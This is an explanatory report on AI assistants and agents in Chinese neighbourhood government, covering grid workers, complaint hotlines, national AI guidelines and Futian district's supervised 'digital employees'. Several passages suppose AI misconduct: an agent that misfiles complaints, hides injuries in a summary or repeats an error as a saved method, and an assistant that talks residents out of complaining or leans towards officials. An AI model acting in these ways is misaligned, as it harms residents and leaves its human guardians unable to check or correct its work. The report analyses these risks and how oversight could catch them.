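# Whose values AI agents serve in China's neighbourhood government

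## How Chinese neighbourhoods are governed, and where values enter an AI agent

Local governments in China are adding AI assistants to neighbourhood government, the level at which residents ask about permits, complain about parking and quarrel over leaking pipes. In Xinyang, a city in Henan province, an assistant works in residents' group chats on WeChat, the messaging app. On 10 August 2026 a resident, Zhang Yue, tagged it and asked what paperwork a new café needs. It replied almost at once with a list that included a business licence and a food licence. A little later Li Xin, who works for the neighbourhood, posted where the city issues the licences and offered to send the address. In *为每个网格配一个不下班的管家（AI在河南）*, a report for the newspaper *Henan Daily*, 卢 and 李 (2026) add that residents also make complaints by tagging the assistant. The system records each complaint and forwards it to the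 department responsible.

The city has connected the software to more than 10,000 chat groups and says it reaches 1.585 million people. The city also reports that the system has answered over 110,000 enquiries, received 1,025 complaints and suggestions, and collected 2,264 "problem leads". Suyu district in Suqian, Jiangsu province, runs similar assistants, which sort residents' opinions and forward them to neighbourhood staff, according to People's Daily Online's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026).

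A café licence is an easy case because Zhang and the city wanted the same thing. Complaints about a neighbour or the office that runs the assistant are harder, and how they are handled depends on the governing structure behind the chat group.

### From the district to the grid

Li Xin is a grid worker. Grid workers are community workers, usually paid, who each watch over a small area (a "grid"), help its residents and report incidents to the authorities. China is a Party-state, in which Communist Party bodies direct government bodies at every level. In a city, the chain of authority runs from the district down to the subdistrict, the urban community and finally the grid. Each community is run by a residents' committee, which is self-governing by law, but in practice the Party leads it and higher offices assign it many state tasks. Townships and villages have a parallel structure, and government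 at all these lowest levels is usually called grassroots governance.

Pei's *Grid Management* traces the grid to Beijing's Dongcheng district, which in 2004 divided its territory into plots of 10,000 square metres. The district gave each plot a team that included a police officer, a judicial officer and the head of a Party branch. Many places now define grids by number of households instead, commonly 300 to 500 per grid. 朱 and 崔's *网格化与基层社会治理* (2025) dates the earliest trials to 2003 and reports that grids now cover nearly all urban and rural communities.

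The number of people doing this work is harder to pin down, because the counts come province by province. Henan has 873,000 grid workers on 341,000 grids, according to 冯, 赵 and 石 (2026), in *党建引领基层高效能治理一线调研丨一张“网”，如何兜住千家事*. Pei's 2020 figures for five other provinces add up to about 1.2 million. A national total of several million therefore seems likely, but far fewer would be full-time staff. Sanmenxia, in Henan, counts delivery riders as part-time grid workers, and Pei found that only 3 per cent of grid workers in Dazhou, Sichuan, were paid full-timers. Pei suspected that most grids were relabelled neighbourhood committees. The central authorities tried to change that in 2024, when they ordered a system of professional community workers to be set up within five years. The stated aim was to "maintain social stability and consolidate the party's long-term rule", according to the South China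 Morning Post's *It helped China enforce zero-Covid*.

Grid workers deliver services and report on residents, often using the same records. In Xiong'an, a new city in Hebei province, a woman alone at home with a high fever rang her grid worker late one night. The grid worker searched the community's database of residents, found that a doctor lived upstairs, and the two of them got her to hospital. 郭 (2026), in *雄安日记丨智慧社区里，感受屏幕背后的暖意*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, presents the story as an example of warmth behind the screen. Mittelstaedt (2021), in *The grid management system in contemporary China*, opens with a less comfortable use of similar records. In February 2020, during the coronavirus outbreak, court staff in Beiliu, Guangxi, used population data collected by grid workers to fill in missing addresses and phone numbers, and served 31 summonses that they had failed to deliver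 before.

Mittelstaedt argues that in this system "service collapses into policing". The best evidence for this is a list of duties that the city of Jianyang, in Sichuan, issued in 2018. It gives grid workers 135 tasks, of which 83 concern finding and reporting "hidden dangers", from fire risks to public security, and 25 concern collecting basic information. Service to residents has no heading of its own. The argument has limits, because residents also want hidden dangers such as blocked fire exits to be found. But the city set the categories that workers fill in.

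Higher offices also do the scoring. Mittelstaedt compares the scoring sheets of six localities from 2016 to 2019. Three give residents' ratings no separate score. One township in Shanxi province allots them 10 points out of 100, against 80 for information and statistics, and a subdistrict in Hanzhong allots them 15. But Shuangluo, a township in Sichuan, allots them 40, so the weight of residents' opinion is a local choice and can be raised.

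Workload has the same effect as the scoring. *万能”网格员成了“全能兜底者* (田, 龚 and 张, 2026), written for the official magazine *Banyuetan*, found that grid workers spend most of their time on tasks that government departments hand down. One interviewee looks after more than 500 households, and community workers said AI should take over the routine questions. The central authorities acknowledge the overload. 人民日报's *夯实基层社会治理根基（“十五五”开好局起好步）* (2026) reports that all 38,000 townships and subdistricts have now published lists of their duties, and presents the lists as a way to mark the limits of grassroots responsibility.

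### Complaints, petitions and disputes

Residents can bypass the grid by using the 12345 hotline, the government's phone and online line for complaints and requests. Hangzhou opened its line in June 1999 and later merged 75 others into it. In 2024 it handled 8.63 million contacts with about 770 operators, and the city reports that 99 per cent of callers were satisfied, 郑 (2026) writes in *China City News*. Cities differ in who runs the line. In Shaoyang, in Hunan province, the social work department of the city's Party committee runs it. Li Rongwei, an official there, told 郑 that the department's main strength is that, as a "political organ", it can make separate government departments work together. Beijing's version, which requires offices to act on a complaint as soon as it arrives, has spread to Tianjin, Shandong, Henan and elsewhere, and 人民日报 presents it as a national model. Many cities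 now use AI to sort the calls.

Petitioning is the older and riskier route. A petitioner asks higher authorities to redress a wrong, often one committed by local officials. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, petitioners can spend years in a system that rarely produces results, and the authorities have long treated their desperation as a public order problem. Grid workers are part of the response. Pei cites 2019 rules from Chonggang, a township in Ningxia, that require them to visit petitioners once a week and "key petitioners" every day, and that penalise workers whose poor performance leads to a collective petition or protest. In Suzhou, at sensitive times of year, grids passed the phone numbers and physical descriptions of "key individuals" to the city's office in Beijing, which intercepts petitioners. These local rules and practices date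 from some years ago and may not be typical. Townships that lose marks for petitions still have a reason to prevent them, even though national guidelines of July 2026 ask officials to make it easier for people to voice demands, as People's Daily's *China unveils guidelines to strengthen social work* (2026) reports.

The same guidelines call for wider use of the Fengqiao Experience, a Mao-era model, revived under Xi Jinping, of settling conflicts locally before they reach higher authorities. Its slogan is that small matters will not leave the village, big ones will not leave the township, and no conflict will be passed upward. 央视新闻's *书写新时代基层治理的民生答卷* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, describes a case from the model's home area in Zhejiang province, where village officials stepped in when neighbours argued over water dripping from an awning. China now has 2,849 county centres that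 house police, courts, prosecutors and petition offices together, and the broadcaster credits them with helping to settle 7.126 million disputes in the first half of 2026. Neighbours arguing over an awning probably all want quick local mediation, but a dispute with the village officials themselves is different, and the number of settlements doesn't show the terms on which people settled.

Chinese officials use the term "social governance" for delivering local services, settling disputes and preventing unrest, which they treat as one task. An AI assistant in a neighbourhood chat group therefore works for an office that does not separate the three.

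### One agent, four parties

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, rather than only answering questions. Chinese officials and reporters use the word more loosely. When Hangzhou's Shangcheng district launched two assistants in March 2025, 张 (2025) reported that local governance had entered the "era of agents", although one of the two, as described, mainly answers grid workers' questions. Xinyang's assistant is between a chatbot and an agent. It looks up stored answers, but it also takes in complaints and passes them to departments. A resident who gets a bad answer can ask someone else, but may never see the consequences if the system sends a complaint to the wrong department or labels it a security matter.

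An agent acts on behalf of a person or body, called its principal. "Alignment" usually means that an AI system does what its principal intends, and in the simplest case the only principal is the user. Neighbourhood government involves at least four parties: the user who types the message, the office that deploys the system, the state above that office, and the person affected by the outcome.

田 and colleagues describe a dispute in which a grid worker, Yang Hao, was caught between two neighbours over air conditioner noise and eventually brought in a legal professional. If an AI agent had taken the first complaint, the complainant would have wanted quiet. The office would have wanted to close the case before its deadline, preferably without a call to 12345. The state would have wanted the quarrel to end locally and leave a record. The neighbour with the air conditioner, who had not used the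 agent, would have wanted a hearing and perhaps no record of the complaint. An agent that offered to mediate might have pleased all four. One that told the complainant the noise was within the legal limit and marked the case as resolved might have served the office well but the complainant badly.

This does not mean the agent should simply obey the resident, since residents make unfair complaints and the neighbour has interests too. The state is not a single party in practice either, since the central government may want to hear about a problem that a subdistrict would like to keep quiet. Calling such an agent "aligned" is uninformative without specifying whom it is aligned with.

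### Where values enter

Some of the values are already in the model when an office acquires it. Chinese rules require developers to use training data from legitimate sources and to improve its accuracy, and on political questions the Party line determines what counts as accurate, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek*, an analysis of the Chinese company's widely used language models. Developers also test their models on benchmark questions, at least one of which asked the model to pick the reasoning that refutes an argument for Taiwanese independence. The analysis reports that DeepSeek's answers still leaned towards Party interpretations after the code that censors them was removed. It links this to "public opinion guidance", the Party's practice of steering opinion by choosing and framing information as well as deleting it. Such a lean hardly matters for a café licence, but it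 could matter a good deal to someone who asks whether a demolition order is lawful.

An office can add its own values without retraining the model, through the instructions and knowledge base it gives the system. The district behind the Xinyang assistant wrote more than 20,000 standard answers in 17 subject areas. Shangcheng's assistant for grid workers runs on DeepSeek's technology and draws on model cases of social work and more than 5,000 policy documents from the province, the city, the district and lower levels. A grid worker, You Guanjun, told Zhang that this makes its answers more authoritative than those of ordinary chatbots. When You Guanjun asked it about a leaking flat, it advised finding the cause, taking evidence to the property manager, asking the community to mediate, turning to government departments, and only then taking legal action. The Fengqiao Experience recommends the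 same order, but so would many lawyers, and the advice may not come from the policy documents. A resident who receives it cannot tell whether it reflects policy or common sense.

Superiors also judge the office by targets. 央视网's *民生一件事｜用服务“力度”提升社区治理“温度” 让民生诉求件件有回音* (2026) reports that Dinglan, a subdistrict of Hangzhou, has 343 chat groups for 61,486 households. Officials there report finding more than 6,000 problems, dealing with 97 per cent of them, and receiving a 98 per cent approval rate. The total combines public security risks with fire safety and property management. In Xiong'an, where AI ranks residents' complaints by frequency, the headline result is that calls to 12345 about the community fell by half. At least part of that fall looks like real improvement, since the community added 160 charging points after the system flagged a rise in complaints about charging for electric bikes.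 But complaints also fall when people give up, or when a polite assistant talks them out of calling. An office that tunes an agent to reduce complaints cannot tell from that number why they fell.

The last point of entry is who can see the output, overrule it or appeal against it. In Xiong'an the ranked complaints go to the phone of the community's Party secretary. In Suzhou the local survey office of the National Bureau of Statistics built a model that picks the ten most prominent topics each day from tens of thousands of 12345 requests. 顾 (2025) says the model is meant to support official decisions, including by warning of risks. Officials see the pattern across all residents' messages, while residents see the reply to their own. In some places officials also use AI to flag individual residents as risks. Officials can overrule the system too, and it is a real safeguard that a grid worker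 who reads the chat group can correct a wrong answer within minutes. A resident who objects to how the office has handled a complaint can call 12345 or petition, but either step may count against the office, which the resident still has to deal with.

Three questions help apply these points to a particular system: who sets its goal, who receives its output, and what happens when a resident and the office want different things. In Xinyang, the city and its districts set the goal, which they describe as convenient service for residents and less work for staff. The resident gets an answer, the grid worker can read the exchange, and the departments get the complaints. In the city's command hall, staff from the police, urban management and other departments watch a screen showing frequent issues and case-handling figures. 卢 and 李 do not mention any way for a resident to reopen a complaint that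 a department has closed.

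## The national rules for AI in government offices

Xinyang's assistant is part of a national campaign, which China's central government, the State Council (2025), stepped up in August 2025 with its "AI Plus" opinions. Such opinions set goals for lower offices and leave much of the method to them. The State Council wants uptake of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets cover the whole economy and set no quota for government offices, although an ambitious district might treat them as one.

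Governance is one of the campaign's six fields. The State Council wants services that identify what people need and plan for it in advance, and it wants AI to help with paperwork from start to finish. It also wants more AI in "public security early warning" and in "maintaining and shaping national security". It tells officials to introduce AI into government affairs in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way, but doesn't give the same caution for the security uses.

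### Thirteen suggested uses

More detailed instructions followed in October 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) with the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Large models are the kind of AI behind chatbots. The agencies offer the guidelines as a "basic reference" for government departments and set no penalty for ignoring them. The guidelines suggest 13 uses in four groups, and the descriptions make it fairly clear who would receive the output of each.

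| Group | Suggested uses | Who receives the output |
|---|---|---|
| Government services | Answering questions; helping with paperwork; matching people and firms with policies that benefit them | Residents, firms and the staff who check their papers |
| Social governance | Inspecting by drone, camera and sensor; assisting law enforcement; predicting market risks | Inspectors, enforcement officers and regulators |
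| Office work | Drafting documents; finding information; sorting and assigning tasks | Office staff |
| Decision support | Warning of disasters; planning emergency responses; assessing policies; reviewing projects | Officials who make the decisions |

Only the three uses in the first group produce something mainly for residents and firms. A system might guide an applicant to the right form, fill in part of it, track the application and help a clerk review it. Another might search for people who qualify for a benefit but have not claimed it. In these cases the resident and the office usually want the same thing, as with the café licence in Xinyang.

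In the social governance group, inspection mostly concerns bridges, gas pipes and drains, but it also includes spotting "anomalous behavior" in camera footage. In law enforcement, a system would log case data as officers work, look up similar cases and recommend how to handle the new one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the guidelines, says they encourage offices to make surveillance more effective. That fairly describes these two uses, but not most of the others.

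For someone with a complaint, the most important use is probably task sorting, which the agencies list under office work. A model would classify incoming documents, calls and work orders, rank them by priority and help assign them. In policy assessment, a model would analyse public feedback and satisfaction to judge how far a policy has met the objectives the office has already chosen.

### The "supportive" role and the control of answers

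The agencies give AI a "supportive" role in government, and their descriptions of the 13 uses mostly fit that role, with systems that help, suggest and recommend. However, the guidelines don't list any decisions that a person must make, and each department defines the "application methods and boundaries" for itself. If a model ranks a complaint as minor and a busy clerk accepts the ranking, the model has in effect decided how long the resident waits, even though its role is officially supportive.

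Agents make the boundary harder to draw. In their October guidelines, the agencies encourage departments to explore them. Two months later, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Peking University published a report on government agents, *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025). It defines such an agent as one that decides independently, which fits poorly with a "supportive" role. A research report doesn't change the rules, and an office could still make a person approve each important step, but the guidelines don't help it choose those steps.

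The guidelines are stricter about what the public reads. An office that uses a model to answer questions or help with paperwork must have a system for reviewing the content. The agencies suggest manual review, automatic risk controls and checks of one model's answer against another's. Each office chooses the measures that suit its circumstances, so residents can't be sure that a person has read the answer. The stated aims are to prevent invented answers, keep the model within the office's business and protect the government's credibility. Residents also benefit from accurate answers. The review requirement covers services to the public, and its examples don't include sorting complaints. However, the agencies also call for general testing and monitoring of accuracy, which could catch a system that often sends complaints to the wrong place.

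Departments must also set up "reasonable mechanisms" for deciding which questions a model should answer and which it should refuse, and must deal promptly with illegal, harmful or "sensitive" content. The agencies don't list the forbidden subjects in the guidelines, but they tell departments to follow the national rules on generative AI, which also cover public chatbots. Some refusals are sensible. An assistant that handles licences shouldn't give medical advice, and a wrong answer about a court deadline could make someone lose a case. But if a resident asks whether officials acted lawfully in clearing a building, the office that might be at fault can decide that the question is sensitive. The guidelines don't require the office to explain the refusal or refer the resident to someone who can answer.

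Under the same passage, departments should use the news media's strengths in content review to "properly review and approve training data". Editors can catch factual errors and outdated policy, but Chinese news organisations work under Party supervision, and their experience of review includes deciding what is politically acceptable. The provision therefore allows the Party's public opinion guidance to shape the model before any resident uses it.

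### Who chooses the model

The guidelines allow provinces to run models centrally and supply them to the governments below. Prefecture-level cities, the next tier down, follow their province's requirements. Governments at county level and below should "in principle" use the models and computing power of the level above, and should not build and deploy their own. In most cities, urban districts have the same rank as counties, so the rule also covers the offices that run neighbourhood assistants.

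The agencies want to avoid waste, security gaps and what they call "model silos". They had some reason to worry about duplication. The *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, from CAICT, the state academy that co-wrote the report on agents, had already listed more than 50 large models in use by provincial and local governments. For common tasks such as answering questions, the guidelines also limit offices to products that developers have filed with the internet regulator.

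As a result, the office nearest the resident does not usually choose the model. It can still write the instructions and fill the knowledge base, as the district behind Xinyang's assistant did with its standard answers. But if the model avoids a subject or favours the official side of a dispute, a grid worker can only correct the individual answer and ask higher offices for a change. Those offices serve many districts and may never hear from the resident.

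There are still good reasons for the rule. Few counties have the staff to test a large model properly, and a shared one costs less and is easier to secure. Central supply also makes it harder for county leaders to train a model to play down complaints about them, although they could partly achieve this through local instructions.

Shanghai's plans show how central supply might work. The municipal government has invited bids, capped at 65.98 million yuan, for a set of shared agents and knowledge bases to run on one citywide model platform. Minhang, one of the city's districts, has issued its own tender, capped at 18.47 million yuan, for a platform to manage models from several sources and develop applications. The district could use that platform to run the city's models, so the purchase would not necessarily conflict with the rule, but it suggests that "in principle" leaves a well-funded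 district some discretion. Both documents are invitations to bid, so they do not show that the systems are in use.

### What residents can ask for

The October guidelines do give residents some protection. Offices must display prominent warnings about a model's limits and label its output. They must collect feedback from users, protect personal information, keep logs and audit them. They must sign service agreements with users that set out each side's rights and duties.

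Most of these measures help residents judge an answer, but few help them change an outcome. The agencies want offices to address users' requirements and use feedback to improve the system, but they do not require an office to reopen the case that prompted the feedback. They mention personal information once, in a passage mainly about keeping state and work secrets out of the models. The service agreements could contain stronger rights, but the agencies set no minimum terms.

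The full text of the guidelines gives residents no right to appeal against a decision that AI helped to make, to refuse AI, or to deal with a person instead. It also doesn't require an office to explain how a model ranked a complaint. Labels are little help, because a resident who calls a hotline never sees the screen that shows the ranking. Residents may have remedies under general laws on administrative review or personal information, and they can still complain through 12345.

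### Protecting local staff from "digital formalism"

Frontline workers get more specific protection. The Cyberspace Administration of China tells departments to follow two earlier sets of rules against "formalism", the Party's term for going through the motions to satisfy superiors. One set targets its digital form, "formalism at the fingertips", which includes pointless tasks in apps and online systems. Departments must avoid chasing technical novelty, building duplicate systems, forcing people to use them, and collecting the same data repeatedly.

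Here, directives from above help people at the bottom. A grid worker who has to enter one household's details in three systems can point to a national rule against it. Residents also gain if the worker spends the time saved on visits, and they might be spared repeated requests for the same papers. The ban on forced use could also cover a resident who doesn't want to deal with a chatbot, though the passage concerns burdens on grassroots staff and it would be a stretch to treat it as a right to refuse AI. The guidelines give workers no channel for reporting a superior who breaks the rule.

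The Party's Central Committee and the State Council took the same position in their July 2026 guidelines on social work. According to Xinhua's official summary, the two bodies want full use of the duty lists for townships and subdistricts, and a system for screening the tasks that departments pass down to villages and communities. They also want to merge the grids that different departments have created, and to continue the clean-up of the many official signboards that local organisations have to hang.

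Other directives create the opposite incentive. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the guidelines, nine departments told local governments in December 2026 to count the results of "high-value" AI uses in the relevant evaluations. Evaluating results is better than counting logins, but an office that needs to show its superiors good results has a reason to press staff and residents to use the system, which is roughly what the rule against formalism forbids.

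### AI agents and the meaning of "user"

The October guidelines mention agents only in passing. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the first national rules written for agents, in a set of opinions. In the opening, translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, the three bodies likewise define agents partly by their autonomous decision-making. They want agents to spread step by step, starting with the easier uses.

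The provision on permissions is the most important for residents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which translates the whole document, lists three kinds of decision: those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. Users have the right to know what an agent does on its own and to overrule it, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation. On paper, this goes well beyond the "supportive" role described in October, because it requires someone to set the agent's limits in advance.

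The opinions do not specify whether the "user" of a government agent is the resident or the office. The user of an assistant on a private phone is rarely in doubt, since the owner gives the instructions and lives with the results, but in a chat group like Xinyang's the question matters a great deal. Suppose a resident reports a leaking pipe and an agent classifies the report as a quarrel between neighbours. If the resident is the user, the resident should know about the classification and be able to overrule it, but if the user is the grid worker or the department, the provision protects the office's control over its own software. A neighbour accused in the report is not a user on either reading, so the provision does not protect them.

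The evidence is mixed on whether the opinions are aimed at individual users or institutions. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official lists privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks. The official's examples of agents are phone assistants, assistants built into devices and cloud-based agents, which suggest an individual user. But Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, thinks the opinions are aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned firms and large platforms, according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a digest of coverage by the news outlet Caixin. Wang's view fits the list of uses, which includes help with administrative approvals, round-the-clock policy advice, and the recognition of "abnormal behavior"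 for public safety.

A user's authority over an agent, whoever the user is, applies only within the law, social morality and ethical norms. The three bodies also want professional institutions with experience of content review to help keep agents in line with "mainstream societal values", much as the October guidelines bring in the news media. They list "public opinion guidance" and emotional counselling among the uses for information services, but these are meant for publishers and content platforms, and the opinions contain no instruction for a neighbourhood office to steer what residents think. A resident's final say would still not extend to making an agent help with something the authorities regard as contrary to mainstream societal values.

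The rules on responsibility are less developed than those on permissions. For sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where agents may operate and can require filing, testing and recalls. Geopolitechs expects agents for government approvals, courts and public security to face these stricter controls. The opinions also propose keeping records so that an agent's actions can be traced in important uses. These records would help an investigator establish what happened, but not who must put it right. For that, the three bodies rely partly on user agreements and platform rules. A *People's Daily* commentary on the opinions acknowledged that defining responsibility would be a new and unavoidable question. Some places have gone further, including Shenzhen's Futian district, which has its own rules for its AI systems.

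### What the July and December guidelines add

The July 2026 guidelines on social work deal with AI only briefly, but they set out the aims of the offices that will use it. In Xinhua's official summary, the Central Committee and the State Council link social work to the Party's long-term rule, the country's stability and people's happiness. They ask officials to hear residents' demands and handle them better, settle conflicts locally, protect the lawful rights of social groups, strengthen "ideological and political guidance", and use digital and smart technology more widely in social work. The summary's only reference to governing algorithms is in a passage on delivery riders and similar workers, and it concerns internet platforms rather than the government's own systems.

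An agent that follows these aims has no clear instruction for when they conflict. For example, homeowners may have a lawful demand that local officials don't want to spread. MERICS (2025), a German research institute on China, describes social governance as a mix of Mao-era mobilisation, digital surveillance and Party-led services, intended to make people internalise the Party's norms. It published that judgement almost a year before the July guidelines, which contain real commitments on rights and petitions. But the summary places those commitments under the Party's overall leadership and mentions no independent body that could enforce them against the Party.

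In their urban governance guidelines of 2 December 2026, *住房城乡建设部等9部门关于实施“人工智能+城市治理”行动的意见* (2026), the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development and eight other departments set a target of creating a number of "urban governance agents" by 2030. They want agencies to share data across departments and levels of government, and to build datasets for fields including traffic, public security and emergency response. They also want government services to use pooled data on "people, homes and firms" to accept applications, check documents and flag risks.

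Pooled data can save a resident from proving the same address to five offices. It could also let an office see a complaint about a landlord alongside the complainant's own housing and business records. The departments do not propose this use, but pooling the data would make it easier, and the resident would be unlikely to notice.

The Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development and its partners also want residents' committees, homeowners' committees and property companies to work together under the leadership of the community's Party organisation, and they want AI to improve the property companies' services. These bodies often have different interests. Homeowners may want lower fees or a new manager, while the company wants to keep its contract and the residents' committee wants the dispute to end. An agent serving all of them would need a rule for whose request comes first, and the only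 ranking in that passage puts the Party organisation at the top.

Private investment may give these systems another interest to serve. The December guidelines encourage venture funds and other private investors to help develop and run AI services, according to Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026) and its Chinese-language report. The October guidelines had already suggested that companies build and operate systems and that governments pay for them by use. A company paid this way earns more when more of residents' business goes through its software, even if talking to a grid worker would have served them better.

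## Futian district's digital employees

Futian, a central district of Shenzhen in Guangdong province, has gone further than most in moving from drafting assistants to agents. In February 2025 it gave its departments 70 "digital employees" that run on DeepSeek's R1 model and cover 240 tasks, including document work, emergency management and attracting investment. According to Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees* (2025), the district connected the model to 120 million items of government data gathered over a decade, including policies, service guides and past cases.

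Each "employee" is an account. *“AI数智员工”将带来哪些变革* (2025), a newspaper report compiled from Xinhua and Red Star News, cites Li Xiaoming, a district data official, as saying that most departments had one or two. The 70 accounts served 35 government units.

The same report describes the case of a Mr Hu, who broke his leg at work, disagreed with the compensation and applied for labour arbitration. A staff member uploaded the hearing record, the finding that the injury was work-related and the assessment of his disability. The system looked up the relevant rules and extracted the main points for the award, including the sum due. The staff member checked and adjusted these, then generated the award in the standard format. The job took less than four minutes, compared with half a day previously.

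Mr Hu probably wanted a quick award, but he and his employer also needed someone to weigh the evidence. The four minutes include the staff's check. Staff may have known the case well from the hearing, which would make the check better than its length suggests.

### What the district's figures measure

The district reports that the system corrects official documents to the required layout with more than 95 per cent accuracy and cuts review time by 90 per cent. It also reports an error rate below 5 per cent, which appears to be the same result as the accuracy figure. Reports differ on which task was cut from five days to a few minutes. Global Times says it was "personalized content generation", while a district spokeswoman said it was producing a government circular, according to Wang (2025), in *AI 'employees' help streamline city services*.

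None of these figures measures whether residents got a better outcome. A perfectly formatted letter can still refuse a benefit to someone who qualifies, and review time can fall because software catches mistakes or because reviewers stop looking for them. The district could learn more by counting how often it reverses a decision, or how many people complain again about the same problem.

宋, 林 and 党 (2026) report in *43类数智员工上岗 深圳福田让AI走进政务一线* that by 2026 the district had handled 2.02 million matters, including a million requests from residents, and closed all of them on time. Satisfaction in follow-up calls rose from 48 per cent to about 70 per cent. The reporters don't date the lower figure, so it is unclear how much of this large rise came after the district introduced AI. Roughly three in ten responses still fell short of satisfied, even though the district closed every case on time.

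宋 and colleagues also describe a doctor, Wang Yagang, who was training in another city when the district's service platform texted him about updating his medical licence. AI guided him through the documents, an official helped him by video, and he finished in about ten minutes without travelling home. The story comes from a favourable report, but it describes a better result for a resident, and the district contacted him first.

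### How version 2.0 handles a task

Futian launched version 2.0 on 6 March 2026. According to *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0* (Wei, 2026), the new system can break a task into parts, schedule the work, make decisions on its own and correct its errors. The district was trying out the first agents at neighbourhood service points and planned to add more once it had confirmed they were reliable.

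Early reports tied the launch to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had become hugely popular in China that spring. China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026) described version 2.0 as equipped with OpenClaw. Xiao Yanghua, chief scientist of the contractor, Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology, described it similarly in an interview for Chen's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026). The developers' project page, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *GenericAgent* (2026), instead lists Futian's product, DinTal Claw, as powered by GenericAgent, a program of about 3,000 lines. The page compares GenericAgent with OpenClaw, which has about 530,000. The developers' account is more likely to be right about the code, and the press probably used "OpenClaw" as shorthand for this type of agent.

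*GenericAgent* (2026), a technical report from a joint laboratory of the contractor and Fudan University, explains how the engine works. The software gives a language model the task and some notes from earlier work. The model either answers or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The model has nine tools for reading and editing files, running code, reading and operating web pages, managing the agent's memory and asking a person questions.

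Xiao presents the small number of tools as a way to keep the system secure and under control. Having few tools does make the agent's actions easier to log. But one of the nine tools runs code, and the technical report acknowledges that it could in theory do the work of all the others. Effective limits on the agent therefore have to come from the network and the account's permissions.

In one of Futian's two main examples, a business asks to change the hygiene licence for its premises. The agent downloads and checks the seven required documents, including identity papers and hygiene permits, then writes a report with a recommended conclusion. A member of staff then reads the report. This takes minutes, whereas a manual pre-check could take a working day.

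The other example is an analysis of complaints, for instance about cosmetic clinics. A researcher gives a single command, and the agent sorts past complaints, looks for causes and weak procedures, compares the practice of other large cities and drafts recommendations. In March, Wei reported that this work, which used to take between two weeks and a month, was almost instant. In June, 宋 and colleagues put it at one day, a more reassuring figure because a person reviews the result.

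Xiao told China Daily that the system runs on the "government's external network", which, despite the name, connects government offices and is separate from the public internet. The district says its data stay inside the network and that it can trace the agent's commands. It is less clear how much the agent can open within that network. The general version of GenericAgent can control a computer's files, keyboard and browser, and it keeps the browser's existing logins. If Futian's version does the same, it could open any system the staff member is logged in to. Giving the agent a separate account with narrow permissions would be safer.

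When a task fails, the engine first tries a small correction, then a different approach, and finally stops and asks a person. It saves a method for future use only after the method has run successfully. This works well for a broken link or a missing file, but a complaint filed under the wrong heading produces no error message, so the agent could save that mistake as a successful method and repeat it. The technical report notes that the engine underestimates the length of Chinese text, so a long task could exceed what the model can handle at once. The contractor may have corrected this for Futian, where nearly all the documents are in Chinese.

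### The human guardian

Futian's main safeguard, a set of interim rules the district issued in September 2024, predates both versions. The rules cover "government-assisting intelligent robots", a term that includes software, and require each department to name a guardian for every system it uses. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet for legislators about to visit Shenzhen, the systems may not decide independently and their output takes effect only after the guardian confirms it.

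The district's human resources bureau first drafted these as rules for "robot employees". It answered three residents, who worried about data leaks, loss of control and worse service, in its *意见征集的情况反馈表*, a table of replies to public comments. The bureau promised the systems would operate only within preset limits and departments could stop them in an emergency. Departments would also regularly assess the quality of service and use the results to decide whether to keep a system. Residents would find published assessments far more useful than figures for the accuracy of format correction.

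*City officials looking for DeepSeek help* (Ma, 2025) reports that Gao Zeng, deputy head of the district's data bureau, said in 2025 that AI could not make independent decisions and might produce biased results because of its training data. Gao also said the guardian was accountable for everything the system did. Li said the purpose of naming one person was to stop staff from blaming the machine. 宋 and colleagues report that the guardians are permanent government employees, so the district can't pass the responsibility down to temporary workers.

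A year later, "autonomous decision-making" was a selling point. The change is partly in wording, because the 2024 rules already defined the robots as systems that perceive, decide and interact "semi-autonomously or fully autonomously". The same rules said the robots' decisions had no effect without a guardian. The two provisions are compatible if the agent chooses the steps and a person approves the result. On paper, the guardian requirement is stricter than the "supportive" role in the national guidelines.

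But the steps determine what the guardian sees. If an agent groups 300 complaints about refunds with 50 about injuries and calls them all "contract disputes", the guardian receives a report that almost entirely hides the injuries. The employee who used to spend two weeks on such a report had read the complaints. A guardian who reads only the summary can judge whether it is plausible, but not whether it is right.

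Whether one guardian can still check the work therefore depends on the task. A guardian can open all seven documents for a hygiene licence and compare each with the agent's report. One person cannot check thousands of complaints this way, but reading a sample would help a good deal. If the agent had misfiled 5 per cent of them, a guardian who read 100 at random would almost certainly find at least one error. Assigning complaints to departments is the hardest case, since the district says its software does this within a second. Confirming each assignment would take a guardian longer than that, so either the whole process takes more than a second or the district does not treat the assignment as a decision.

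Version 2.0 gives guardians more to check because it can run several tasks at once. A guardian who is responsible for all the work but can check only some of it may read slowly and lose the time saved, or approve work without checking it. The district has added other controls, including standard procedures, a "negative list" of things the systems must not do, and points at which the software blocks or records important operations. These should catch forbidden actions more reliably than a tired employee would, but they won't catch poor judgement in permitted actions.

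Official language has also become looser. 宋 and colleagues write that AI in Futian is "no longer only" an auxiliary tool and is now part of decision support and grassroots governance, but they report that the district's rules still define it as auxiliary. By then the district had 43 types of digital employee for 43 tasks. It had counted 240 tasks in 2025, so it has probably changed how it counts them.

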